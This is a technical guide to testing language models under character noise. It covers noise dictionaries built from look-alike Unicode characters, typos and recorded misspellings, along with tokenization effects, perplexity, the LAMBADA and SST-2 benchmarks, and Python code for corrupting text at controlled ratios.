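# Testing text models under increasing character noise: noise dictionaries, perplexity and classification accuracy

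## What a character-noise test measures

A character-noise test measures how fast a language model's performance falls as the characters in its input become corrupted. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each next piece from the pieces before it. The tester takes sentences from a published benchmark, replaces a growing share of their letters, and scores the model again at each step. The replacements come from a noise dictionary, a fixed table of the characters that may stand in for each letter. Here is one sentence with none, then 4, then 10 of its 20 letters replaced:

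| Noise ratio | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The doctor was very kind |
| 0.2 | Thė doctör was vęry kiňd |
| 0.5 | Ťhė ďoçtör wàs vęrý kiňď |

In this example, the noise ratio p is the share of letters replaced. In some tests, p is instead the probability of replacing each letter, so a 20-letter sentence at p = 0.2 has four letters replaced on average, but sometimes two or seven.

The test depends on people still being able to read all three lines. If the corruption had destroyed the meaning, a falling score would be expected, and the tester would learn little about the model from it. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that the text stays readable. Six people were asked to restore sentences corrupted with visually similar characters, and even at p = 0.8 they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. So when a model's score collapses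 well before that point, the likely cause is the way the model takes in text.

The test produces a curve of performance against the noise level p. It measures how flat that curve is, and a model that scores lower on clean text may still have the flatter one.

### Tokens, and what one replaced letter does to them

Before most language models receive text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The number is only an index into a table of vectors and doesn't indicate how the token is spelled, so the model has no direct way to tell that "doctor" and "doctör" look alike.

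The tokenizer's vocabulary usually contains whole common words, plus fragments (subwords) that it can combine into rarer words. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used way to build a vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Frequency in the training text therefore determines which strings get their own token. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. They give the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to be a single token in a tokenizer built from web pages than in one built from carefully edited text.

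Corruption turns common strings into rare ones. *TokSuite* gives the example of "doctro" typed for "doctor". Llama 3.2's tokenizer has a single token for the correct word but splits the misspelling into "do", "ct" and "ro". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the misspelling into "doct" and "ro". Replacing a letter with a foreign character tends to be worse than swapping two ordinary letters, because hardly any English fragment contains the foreign character. Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary includes "doctor", "doct" and "r" but has no entry containing ö. If "doctor" becomes "doctör", the whole-word token no longer matches, and neither does any fragment that spans the fifth letter. The tokenizer then produces "doct", followed by however it encodes ö, followed by "r".

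How a tokenizer handles ö depends on its design. Some tokenizers emit an unknown token, a single placeholder for anything the vocabulary cannot express. This token can replace more than one character. Altıntaş and colleagues show that the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, turns the whole Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into one unknown token, so the model can't tell from the token which word was there. Other tokenizers use byte fallback. Their vocabulary includes all 256 values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so they can spell out any character. In the standard encoding, UTF-8, ö takes two bytes, so "doctör" becomes four tokens: "doct", two bytes and "r". This preserves all the information, but the sequence was probably rare or absent in the model's training data.

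Some tokenizers go further and use bytes for everything. The tokenizer for ByT5, also from Google, has 259 vocabulary entries. It represents "doctor" as six tokens and "doctör" as seven, and the tokens for the other five letters are the same in both.

The overview in *TokSuite* lists 11 of its 14 tokenizers as using byte fallback, while mBERT's has an unknown token and TokenMonster ignores characters it does not know. It is unwise to rely on such lists, because *TokSuite* puts the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, under byte fallback but later reports that it produces unknown tokens for an emoji. Encoding a few corrupted sentences and looking at the tokens takes a minute and shows how a tokenizer handles those characters.

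Because of this recutting, or retokenization, changing one letter can alter several tokens. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions between clean and noisy sequences. With 10% of characters corrupted, each character edit produced 2.7 to 3.7 token edits across five tokenizer families, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting an entire word.

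Even a low rate of character noise also damages a large share of words. If a program replaces each letter with probability p, a six-letter word stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)⁶. About 47% of such words contain at least one replaced letter at p = 0.1, 74% at p = 0.2, and 98% at p = 0.5.

### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

A tester can score a language model without giving it any task, by checking how much probability it assigned to the text that actually came next. For one token the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

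NLL = −ln P(token | the tokens before it)

It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL over the N tokens scored:

perplexity = exp[(NLL₁ + NLL₂ + … + NLL_N) / N]

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|
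| 1 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 4.159 |

The NLLs add up to 8.318 and average 2.079, so the perplexity is exp(2.079) = 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1.

If noise lowers the fourth token's probability to 1/65,536 and leaves the other three unchanged, the average NLL rises to 3.81 and the perplexity to about 45. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, so a few tokens to which the model assigns near-zero probability can dominate the figure for a whole text, and corrupted text contains many such tokens.

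Uniform guessing gives a useful reference point for perplexity. A model that ignored its input and guessed uniformly over a vocabulary of V tokens would give every token the probability 1/V. Each NLL, and therefore the average, would be ln V, so the perplexity would be exactly V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the perplexity would be 32,000.

Perplexity can exceed V. This happens when the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the true tokens is below 1/V, because the model confidently puts its probability on other tokens. Such a model predicts the text worse than uniform guessing would. V also depends on the tokenizer, so the same perplexity can mean different things for two models with different tokenizers.

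### The two benchmarks: LAMBADA and SST-2

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected 10,022 passages averaging about 75 tokens, 4,869 for development and 5,153 for testing. In one passage, a character explains how to click a shutter, and the model must supply "camera" after "took the" in the final sentence.

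LAMBADA uses passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. Two people in a row had to guess the word from the whole passage, and then ten guesses from the last sentence alone all had to fail. Only about one candidate in 25 passed these tests. An earlier step removed every passage whose last word received a probability of 0.00175 or more from any of four simple language models. Each of those models would therefore have a perplexity above 1/0.00175, or about 571, on the remaining last words. This selection made LAMBADA hard for the models of its day even without added noise.

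In more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, the answer already occurs earlier in the text, and 48% of the answers are proper nouns. A model can therefore often succeed by finding the right name in the context and repeating it, but noise in the context damages the name it has to find. LAMBADA has no classes and so no chance level in the usual sense, but picking a random capitalised word from the passage is right 7.3% of the time, which is a sensible floor for accuracy.

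SST-2 is a classification task in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. People supplied the correct labels. The task is part of GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks, and has about 70,000 examples. About 67,000 of those are for training, according to *PIXAR* (Tai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a model that reads and writes text as images.

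According to *GLUE* (2018), the tasks in the collection have balanced classes unless the paper notes otherwise, and it notes no exception for SST-2. Guessing should therefore score about 50%. Counting the labels in the split being used is still worthwhile, because accuracy under noise has to be interpreted relative to the score from guessing.

The official test labels are not public, so researchers often report results on the validation set, as in *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model for devices with very little memory. Anyone who does this should not also tune the classifier on that set.

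SST-2 is easy to confuse with the older, five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) used the five-class version, with labels from very negative to very positive and 2,210 test examples. Guessing among five equally frequent classes would give 20% accuracy, so accuracies on the two versions are not comparable.

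### Random noise and chosen edits

The literature uses the word "attack" for two different procedures. In a random-noise test, a program chooses at random which letters to replace, while in an adversarial test, somebody searches for the edits that do the most damage to a particular model. Eger and colleagues contrast their random method with earlier work that found the most harmful character to flip by using a model's gradients, which indicate how its error responds to each change in the input. They considered corrupting only the important words, but decided against it because the important words differ from task to task.

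The sentence about the doctor shows how much the results of random and adversarial tests can differ. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of its 20 letters. If the dictionary offers ten replacements for each letter, the sentence has more than 48 million corrupted versions at p = 0.2. Suppose 1% of them make a classifier change its answer. In a random test, the classifier will be right 99% of the time. An adversary with enough tries will find one of the failures and count the sentence as misclassified. Both results are correct, because the random test estimates how common failures are and the adversarial test establishes that one exists.

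A good result under random noise does not show that a model can withstand an opponent who can probe it. Conversely, a model that breaks after one well-chosen edit may have very few such weak points and a nearly flat curve under random noise. Comparisons between models are even less transferable, because an adversary tailors the edits to one target and they may do little to another. Tao and colleagues leave adversarial edits out of their study of shared noise responses for this reason. Moradi and Samwald add the practical reason that worst-case edits are rare in ordinary use and most methods for finding them need access to the model's internals.

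Noise made of look-alike characters doesn't fit neatly into this division, because people who put a Cyrillic letter in an English word usually do it on purpose, to get past a filter. But if the program picks the letters at random, without using information about the model, the result is still an average over corruptions.

### Where the protocol comes from

The current test developed over four papers. In 2019 Eger and colleagues introduced VIPER ("visual perturber"), which replaces each character independently with probability p, drawing the replacement from up to 20 visually similar characters. They applied it to tasks such as tagging parts of speech and detecting toxic comments. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) combined visual replacement with other character-level corruptions, including shuffled letters, missing vowels and keyboard typos. It tested three noise levels, 0.2, 0.5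 and 0.8, and reported each score as a share of the score on clean text. Tai and colleagues applied visual replacement to models that generate text. They hand-picked look-alikes for every English letter from a Unicode list of confusable characters, replaced a set ratio of the letters in LAMBADA passages and in the question-answering task bAbI, and measured how often the model produced the right word. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used Tai and colleagues' PIXAR dictionary, but returned to replacing each character with a given probability and added perplexity as a measure. It compared a model that processes words as small images with an ordinary token-based one at noise ratios from 0 to 0.5, reporting perplexity on LAMBADA and both accuracy and perplexity on SST-2. Both models predict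 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001, so uniform guessing would give either a perplexity of 32,001, which is a useful baseline because their perplexities under noise differ by orders of magnitude.

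## Choosing or building the noise dictionary

The choice of dictionary determines what kind of damage the test imitates. Most noise dictionaries belong to one of six families:

| Family | Sample entry | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | a → а (Cyrillic), c → ĉ | Words disguised to get past a filter |
| Keyboard neighbours | noise → noide | Slips of the finger |
| Letter-to-digit spelling | noob → n00b | Internet slang and disguised insults |
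| Scanning errors | m → rn | Mistakes of software that reads printed pages |
| Phonetic respellings | attacks → attaks | Spelling by ear |
| Recorded misspellings | hear → thear | Mistakes that writers actually made |

A model that handles one family of noise may fail on another. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested a French-to-English model that represented each word by the average of its letters' vectors. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. After training on clean text, the model scored 4.3 on text with keyboard typos and 12.6 on text with recorded misspellings. Training on keyboard typos raised its score to 29.8 on typos but only to 13.2 on misspellings. Training on recorded misspellings raised its score to 27.5 on misspellings but only to 5.3 on typos.

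*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports more transfer. Training on a mixture of four artificial noise types, each with a 10% chance of affecting a token, also improved the translation of natural errors. So a mixture may transfer where a single type doesn't. With only one dictionary, it is safer to assume the result holds only for that kind of noise, and to choose the dictionary based on the text the model will process in use.

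### Look-alike characters: VIPER's three spaces

VIPER takes a replacement probability p and a character space, which is a rule for finding each letter's neighbours. Eger and colleagues built three character spaces, so "VIPER noise at p = 0.4" is ambiguous unless the tester names the space.

The image-based space represents each character as a 24 × 24 pixel picture, with the rows stacked into a list of 576 numbers. A letter's neighbours are the characters whose lists are closest to its own. Only shape matters, so the neighbours of A include the Greek-looking Λ, and the neighbours of i include the digit 1.

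The description-based space compares characters by their official Unicode names, such as LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE for à, rather than by pictures. Two characters are neighbours if their names mention the same letter in the same case. Many neighbours are accented variants, but some look very different. For example, the Cyrillic letter и looks like a mirrored N, but it is a neighbour of i because its name is CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I.

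In the hand-picked space, each of the 52 upper-case and lower-case English letters has exactly one neighbour, which is the same letter with a mark above or below it, such as ĉ for c.

On average, only four or five of a letter's 20 neighbours in the image-based space are also among its 20 neighbours in the description-based space. Two testers who both report "visually similar" noise may therefore have used mostly different characters.

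The spaces also differ in legibility. The six people in the reader study were university employees and students with native or near-native English, and the study used 60 to 120 sentences per condition. The error rate was the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn the reader's version into the original) divided by the length of the longer version. Readers restored 75% of the sentences exactly with hand-picked noise and 72.5% with no noise, where they still made copying mistakes. The hand-picked noise therefore hardly affected their accuracy.

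Description-based noise was harder to read, and image-based noise was harder still. Eger and colleagues suggest that image-based noise is hardest because it can turn one letter into another, such as h into b, and because it also changes digits and punctuation. In one of their samples, the number in "3,000 workers" looked like "3,080", an error no reader could correct from context.

Readers recovered at least 93% of characters at p = 0.8, but this slightly overstates how well they recovered replaced characters, since about a fifth of all characters were never replaced. If all the errors fell on replaced characters, readers still did very well, getting up to 9% of those wrong in the hardest condition.

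The models' scores fell along virtually identical curves under hand-picked and description-based noise. This is a fairly strong argument for using an easy dictionary, at least for models like the ones in that study, because it lowered their scores just as much and left much less doubt that the text was still readable.

### Look-alike characters: Zéroe, PIXAR and the Unicode list

Comparing raw pixels can miss resemblances that are obvious to a reader. A small raised ˢ, for example, shares few pixels with a full-sized s, and Eger and colleagues noted that their image-based space gives such pairs a low similarity. For the Zéroe benchmark, Eger and Benz therefore used a learned space. They drew a greyscale picture of each of the roughly 65,000 characters in Unicode's Basic Multilingual Plane, which contains most characters in everyday use, and trained a neural network to compress each picture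 into 256 numbers from which it could redraw the character. Zéroe's visual noise replaces a letter with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in this compressed space. The neighbours depend on the trained network, so repeating such a test requires the list of neighbours as well as the method.

For PIXAR, Tai and colleagues followed Zéroe's procedure but hand-picked their own dictionary from the confusables list in Unicode Technical Standard 39. That standard deals with preventing spoofed names, such as a web address with a hidden Cyrillic letter. Choosing the characters by hand let the team make sure that PIXAR's font, Pixeloid Sans, could display every one.

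The current version of the standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), is 18.0.0, dated 27 August 2026. A typical line in its data file, confusables.txt, begins like this:

`0441 ; 0063 ; MA`

The first number is the code of the Cyrillic letter с, and the second is the code of the Latin c. MA is an obsolete field that programs can ignore. The file maps look-alikes to plain characters, but a noise dictionary maps plain characters to look-alikes. To build the entry for c, a tester collects every line whose second field is 0063.

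The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, puts the size of the file at about 6,565 characters. Using all of them would be a mistake, because the list exists to catch possible spoofs and is deliberately generous:

- Some pairs look alike only in certain fonts.
- The list is transitive, meaning that if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, it also pairs X with Z. The Unicode Consortium accepts some odd results for this reason, such as treating the dotless ı and the ordinary i as equivalent.
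- Some characters map to a sequence. The letter œ maps to o followed by e, so it can't replace a single letter.
- The digit 1 maps to l, which is harmless in "he1lo" but confusing in any text that contains numbers.

A smaller companion file, intentional.txt, contains characters that a type designer would probably draw identically in the same typeface, so it is a better starting point for replacements that no reader would notice.

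The mappings also change between versions. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the new file drops many unused lines and includes several corrections and additions from a large backlog of public suggestions. Software libraries adopt such changes at different times. The widely used ICU library moved to Unicode 18 in October 2026, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026). A script that takes its look-alikes from a library could therefore produce a different dictionary after a routine update. Stating the Unicode version helps, but publishing the finished dictionary is better.

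### Keyboards, digits and scanners

A keyboard dictionary lists the keys next to each key. On an English keyboard, the entry for s would contain a, d, w, e, z and x. Belinkov and Bisk used the keyboard layout of each language and replaced one letter in every word.

The replacements are ordinary letters, so this kind of noise never produces an unknown character, and text normalisation does not change it. However, it can produce another real word. G and f are neighbours, so "a good film" can become "a food film", and the reader can tell only from context that something is wrong. In short texts, some sentences will lose the information that the task depends on.

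In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, keyboard typos lowered translation scores much more than recorded misspellings did, but they also affected more words. One French-to-English model had a BLEU score of 42.5 on clean text, 17.4 with recorded misspellings and 8.3 with keyboard typos. The typos hit every word, while the misspelling table had entries for only 41% of the words in the test text, so it's unclear from these scores which kind of error is worse per damaged word.

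Letter-to-digit spelling needs only a small table. The examples "n00b", "w!k!p3d!4" and "1337" (for "leet", slang for elite) in Eger and colleagues' paper give o → 0, i → !, e → 3, a → 4, l → 1 and t → 7. The slang isn't consistent, since 1 stands for l in "1337" but for i in "!d10t". A test dictionary should not give two letters the same replacement, because the original text then can't always be recovered from the corrupted version. The tester must also decide how to handle genuine numbers in the benchmark.

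Scanning errors resemble the neighbours in VIPER's image-based space, because text-recognition software also works from shapes. Typical confusions are m with rn, d with cl, and O with 0. The most realistic way to build a dictionary of scanning errors is to scan printed pages, align the output with a corrected transcription, and count which characters the software confused. Many entries change the length of the text by replacing one character with two, or two with one, so the tester needs to define in advance what counts as one replacement.

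### Respellings and recorded misspellings

Phonetic and misspelling dictionaries usually work on whole words. Eger and Benz generated phonetic respellings with two neural networks, one that converts spelling to pronunciation and one that converts pronunciation back to spelling. The result is often a different spelling of the same sound, such as "attaks" for "attacks". Some results sounded quite unlike the original, so they used a third model to keep only respellings with similar pronunciations. Running this generator once over the benchmark's vocabulary and saving the output produces a dictionary.

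These respellings did little harm. RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, lost at most 10 percentage points of its clean score on any of three tasks, even at the highest noise level of 0.8. With visual noise, it lost more than 40 points on one of those tasks at the lowest level of 0.2. Eger and Benz warn that the same p does not mean equal damage across their noise types. Still, the gap is so large that a published robustness figure means very little without the name of the dictionary.

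The most realistic dictionaries record errors that people have made. Wikipedia is a convenient source because it keeps every earlier version of its articles. When an editor changes a word to a very similar one, the old word was often a mistake.

Belinkov and Bisk built look-up tables of this kind for three languages. Their French table comes from Wikipedia edits and has 65,156 words, with an average of 2.7 recorded errors each. Many of those errors are wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb endings. The German table has 1,344 words and combines Wikipedia edits with texts by language learners. The Czech table has 6,036 words and comes entirely from essays by non-native speakers. To corrupt a text, they replaced every word that had an entry with one of its recorded errors, chosen uniformly at random.

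Most Wikipedia edits are not spelling corrections, so the quality of a noise dictionary built from them depends on how they are filtered. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) describes filters for pairs of sentences from consecutive versions of an article. Both sentences must have 2 to 120 tokens, they must differ in fewer than five tokens, and their edit distance must be at most 30% of the shorter sentence's length. Further filtering is necessary because a small edit may also correct a fact, such as a date. The resulting dictionary records how often each error occurred, so a tester can draw common errors more often than rare ones.

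Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, used simpler rules on individual words. They kept a pair if the two words were one edit apart, had at least two characters each, and contained no numbers or special characters. After going through 320,000 pages they had a dictionary for six languages, called WikiTypo:

| Language | Entries |
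|---|---|
| German | 15,000 |
| French | 14,900 |
| English | 9,370 |
| Spanish | 8,200 |
| Turkish | 4,060 |
| Hindi | 3,300 |

The one-edit rule excludes common typos like "teh" for "the", because the edit distance used here counts swapping two neighbouring letters as two edits. The rule also allows pairs where both words are correct. One German example replaces "hören" ("hear") with "hörten" ("heard"), and a French one replaces "veux" with "veut", the same verb with the ending for a different person. These mistakes are plausible, but they are errors of grammar rather than spelling, so a character-level explanation of the model's failure may not apply to them.

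With roughly a tenth of the words in the test sets corrupted, nine models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points on average. The 13-billion-parameter mT5, the largest version of Google's multilingual model, lost the least, and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, lost the most.

This average mixes three tasks and two kinds of noise. With WikiTypo noise, the models lost 4.4 to 6.5 points on XNLI, where they decide whether one sentence follows from another, and less than one point on SNIPS, where they sort short spoken requests by purpose. In the third task, WikiANN, they mark names of people, places and organisations. Wikipedia editors rarely have to correct misspelled names, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used keyboard noise for this task. They scored the results with F1, which combines how many names the model found with how many of its answers were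 right.

BLOOM ranks last because of that third task, where it lost 8.3 points. On English XNLI with WikiTypo noise it lost 7.1, less than the 10.6 lost by mBERT, a much smaller model. The noise and the task changed together, so it is impossible to tell whether keyboard noise or name-finding caused BLOOM's trouble. The point losses on WikiANN also make mT5 look slightly more robust than it is. Its largest version lost 1.9 points and mBERT lost 3.9, but mT5 started from a clean score of only 45, compared with 90 for mBERT, so each lost about 4.3% of its clean score.

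The comparison between languages has a similar problem. Most models lost more accuracy on English XNLI than on any other language, and Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trace this at least partly to the dictionary. The dictionary's noise corrupted 4,475 verbs and 4,767 nouns in the English test set, compared with 2,537 verbs and 1,863 nouns in the German one. Verbs and nouns carry more of a sentence's meaning than most other words, so the noise may have been more damaging in English.

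### Choices that change the result

**Replacements per character.** A six-letter word has one fully corrupted form if each letter has one replacement, and 64 million if each has 20. This difference seems to matter less than one might expect for models trained only on clean text, since Eger and colleagues found nearly identical curves for the hand-picked and description-based spaces. It matters a great deal once a model has trained on noisy text, because a small dictionary can let the model do well by memorising replacements. When Eger and colleagues added noise to the training data of a model that converts spelling into pronunciation, it helped against hand-picked noise, where the exact test replacements could have appeared in training, but not against description-based noise, where the test replacements were new.

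The program can draw replacements uniformly, which is easiest to reproduce, or by recorded frequency, which is closer to real use. As described, VIPER chooses a neighbour with probability proportional to its distance from the original letter, which taken literally favours less similar neighbours. In the hand-picked and description-based spaces, all neighbours count as equally distant, so the draw is uniform.

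A program normally leaves characters and words without a dictionary entry unchanged, so the text ends up cleaner than the noise setting suggests. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* reports that with natural misspellings, only 20–50% of tokens change even at the maximum rate. Misspelling dictionaries also contain few names, and LAMBADA's answers are often names from the passage. A Wikipedia-based dictionary would probably leave many of these answers intact, which would make LAMBADA under noise look easier than it is with a character-level dictionary.

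**Font coverage** matters for pixel-based models, which read text as rendered images. If the font lacks a character, the renderer may draw an empty box or borrow the character from another font. Either way, the noise distorts the text more than the tester intended. Many fonts also draw the Cyrillic с and the Latin c identically, so a pixel-based model receives the same image with and without that substitution, and the noise cannot change its score. PIXAR's accuracy did fall as noise increased, so at least some of the characters in its dictionary must have looked different from the originals in its font. It is worth counting how many entries look different before comparing a pixel-based model with a token-based one.

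A new dictionary needs its own small reader test to check that people can still recover the text, since legibility varied between character embedding spaces even within VIPER. The original study is easy to copy. A few people read sentences corrupted at the highest planned noise ratio and type what they think the originals were, and the error rate is computed from their answers. Including some uncorrupted sentences shows how many errors are ordinary copying mistakes. No reader should get the same sentence twice.

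### How text normalisation can undo the noise

Many programs normalise text, meaning they convert it to a standard form before using it. This can remove noise without any warning.

Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) replaces characters that the Unicode Standard classes as formatting variants, such as raised or full-width letters, with their plain forms. SentencePiece, the tokenizer software used by mT5 and many other models, applies a version of it by default. Accent stripping splits a letter such as ö into o and a separate mark, then deletes the mark. The "uncased" versions of Google's BERT do this and also convert text to lower case.

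| Replacement | After NFKC | After accent stripping |
|---|---|---|
| t → ᵗ (raised letter) | t | ᵗ |
| a → á | á | a |
| o → ø | ø | ø |
| a → а (Cyrillic) | а (Cyrillic) | а (Cyrillic) |
| f → ſ (long s) | s | ſ |

Both leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged, because it is separate from the Latin one in the Unicode Standard. The stroke in ø also remains, because Unicode has no rule for splitting it from the o.

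A dictionary made only of accented letters is the most vulnerable to accent stripping. Stripping the accents from "Ťhė ďoçtör wàs vęrý kiňď" restores every letter, so an uncased BERT would receive clean text at every noise ratio and its curve would be flat. Eger and colleagues used a similar step as a defence. They replaced each unusual character with the standard character that looked most like it, which brought scores almost back to the clean level under hand-picked noise. A finished product whose tokenizer strips accents really is robust to them, but the test then measures the preprocessing and doesn't show how the model handles characters that survive it.

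Normalisation can also turn one kind of noise into another. The long s (ſ) looks like an f, and confusables.txt lists it under f, but NFKC converts it to s. If a tester replaces the f in "fun" with ſ, the model may therefore receive "sun", a different, correctly spelled word. paultendo counted 31 characters that confusables.txt and NFKC map differently.

### A check to run before testing

The simplest safeguard is to put every entry through the tokenizer and compare what comes out. The following Python function works with tokenizers that have the usual encode and decode functions, and assumes a dictionary of lower-case letters:

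```python
def check(tokenizer, noise):
    for letter, options in noise.items():
        clean = tokenizer.encode("b" + letter + "b")
        for new in options:
            noisy = tokenizer.encode("b" + new + "b")
            text = tokenizer.decode(noisy, skip_special_tokens=True)
            if noisy == clean:
                print(letter, new, "undone")
            elif new not in text:
                print(letter, new, "lost or changed")
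```

"Undone" means that the model would receive the same tokens as for clean text. "Lost or changed" covers unknown tokens, characters that the tokenizer drops, and cases like the long s. An unknown token isn't necessarily a reason to delete the entry, since some tokenizers respond to unfamiliar characters that way, but the write-up should mention it. The tester should either remove undone entries for all models or keep them for all and report how many each tokenizer undoes, because removing them for only some models would give the models different noise.

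For a pixel-based model, the equivalent check is to render each letter and its replacement in the model's own font, at the resolution the model uses, and compare the images. If the images are identical, the noise is invisible to the model. If the replacement appears as an empty box, the font lacks that character. Resolution matters because small text can obscure the change. PIXAR's text, for example, is only eight pixels high, which leaves very little room for an accent.

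The text can also change before it reaches the tokenizer, for example in a script that cleans the benchmark or saves it to a file. Running the check on a few sentences from the end of the pipeline catches these changes too.

### A five-letter sample dictionary

The Unicode Consortium's standard gives the word "scope" as an example of a word that has an identical-looking double in Cyrillic. Its five letters make a convenient small dictionary:

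| Letter | Replacement | Code | Unicode name |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | с | U+0441 | CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ES |
| e | е | U+0435 | CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER IE |
| o | о | U+043E | CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER O |
| p | р | U+0440 | CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ER |
| s | ѕ | U+0455 | CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER DZE |

Readers will hardly notice these replacements. IANA's *cross script homoglyphs 05*, a table for internet domain names, lists the Latin c and its Cyrillic counterpart as identical. NFKC and accent stripping leave all five replacements in place, so the dictionary suits token-based models. The replacements would probably be invisible to a pixel-based model, so the accented letters ĉ, ê, ô, ṕ and ŝ are a better choice there, provided the font has them and nothing strips the accents.

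Replacing every letter that has an entry in the dictionary turns "The doctor was very kind" into "Thе dосtоr waѕ vеry kind". The two look the same on most screens, but 6 of the 20 letters have changed. The other 14 have no entry, so this dictionary can change at most 30% of the sentence's letters.

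## Corrupting text at a controlled ratio

Two tests with "20% noise" can change very different amounts of text. One may replace a fifth of all letters, while the other makes a single edit in a fifth of the words. To make results comparable, the tester has to state the selection rule, log every replacement and report how much of the text actually changed.

### The procedure

1. Mark the eligible characters. These have an entry in the noise dictionary and lie in a part of the text that the test may alter.
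2. Select some of them according to the noise ratio p.
3. Draw a replacement for each selected character from its dictionary entry.
4. Log the position, the old character and the new one.
5. Divide the number of changed characters by the number of all characters in the text. The result is the realised ratio.

The following Python function does all of this for one sentence:

```python
import random

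def corrupt(text, noise, p, seed, exact=False):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    eligible = []
    for i, char in enumerate(text):
        if char in noise:
            eligible.append((rng.random(), i, rng.choice(noise[char])))
    if exact:
        chosen = sorted(eligible)[:round(p * len(eligible))]
    else:
        chosen = [e for e in eligible if e[0] < p]
    result, log = list(text), []
    for _, i, new in chosen:
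        log.append((i, text[i], new))
        result[i] = new
    return "".join(result), log, len(log) / len(text)
```

The count in the last line is only right if every replacement is a single character that differs from the original. Accented letters can break this condition because Unicode can store ṕ as one character or as a p followed by a separate accent. Converting the text and the dictionary to the composed form (NFC) beforehand avoids the problem.

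The seed should combine the number of the random draw with the number of the sentence, as in "draw1-sentence57". If every sentence had the same seed, the program would start each one with the same random numbers. A program that decides independently whether to replace each letter would then replace the first eligible letter in every sentence or in none.

### Independent draws or an exact count

The function supports both published rules, either making independent draws, as Yang and colleagues do, or replacing a set share of the letters, as Tai and colleagues do.

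With independent draws, the number of replacements among n eligible characters has mean np and variance np(1 − p). If the dictionary covers all 20 letters of "The doctor was very kind" and p = 0.1, the mean is 2, the variance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.3. The sentence has no replacements in 12% of draws and five or more in 4%. The share of letters replaced has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as texts get longer. For 300 letters, roughly the length of a LAMBADA passage, it is 1.7 percentage points.

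This spread can affect the score as well as its precision. Accuracy often falls steeply at low noise and then levels off. When it does, the accuracy gained on sentences that happen to stay clean is greater than the accuracy lost on heavily damaged ones, so independent draws give a somewhat higher average accuracy than an exact count at the same p.

Using an exact count also causes problems with short texts, because the count must be rounded. Tai and colleagues went as low as p = 0.01, which is about three letters in a 300-letter passage but only a fifth of a letter in a 20-letter sentence, which rounds to zero. At that ratio, every sentence with fewer than 50 eligible letters would stay unchanged. Exact counts therefore suit long passages, while independent draws suit short sentences at low ratios. To get an exact overall ratio on short sentences, a tester can also pool the eligible letters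 of the whole test set and select from the pool.

### One sentence at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5

This example uses the accented version of the five-letter sample dictionary (ĉ, ê, ô, ṕ and ŝ), because the Cyrillic replacements would be invisible on the page. Six letters of "The doctor was very kind" are eligible. Suppose the program draws these random numbers for them:

| Letter | e in "The" | first o | c | second o | s | e in "very" |
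|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

With independent draws, the program replaces every letter whose number is below p. With an exact count, it multiplies p by six, rounds the result and replaces that many letters, choosing those with the lowest numbers. For p values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the products are 0.6, 1.8 and 3, which round to 1, 2 and 3 letters.

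| p | Rule | Text | Letters replaced | Realised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | either | The doctôr was very kind | 1 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | either | The dôctôr was very kind | 2 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | exact count | The dôctôr was vêry kind | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | independent draws | The dôctôr waŝ vêry kind | 4 | 16.7% |

The realised ratio is far below p throughout because only six of the sentence's 24 characters (counting spaces) are eligible. If p were a share of all 20 letters, p = 0.5 would be impossible, since it would require changing ten letters.

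### Coverage and the realised ratio

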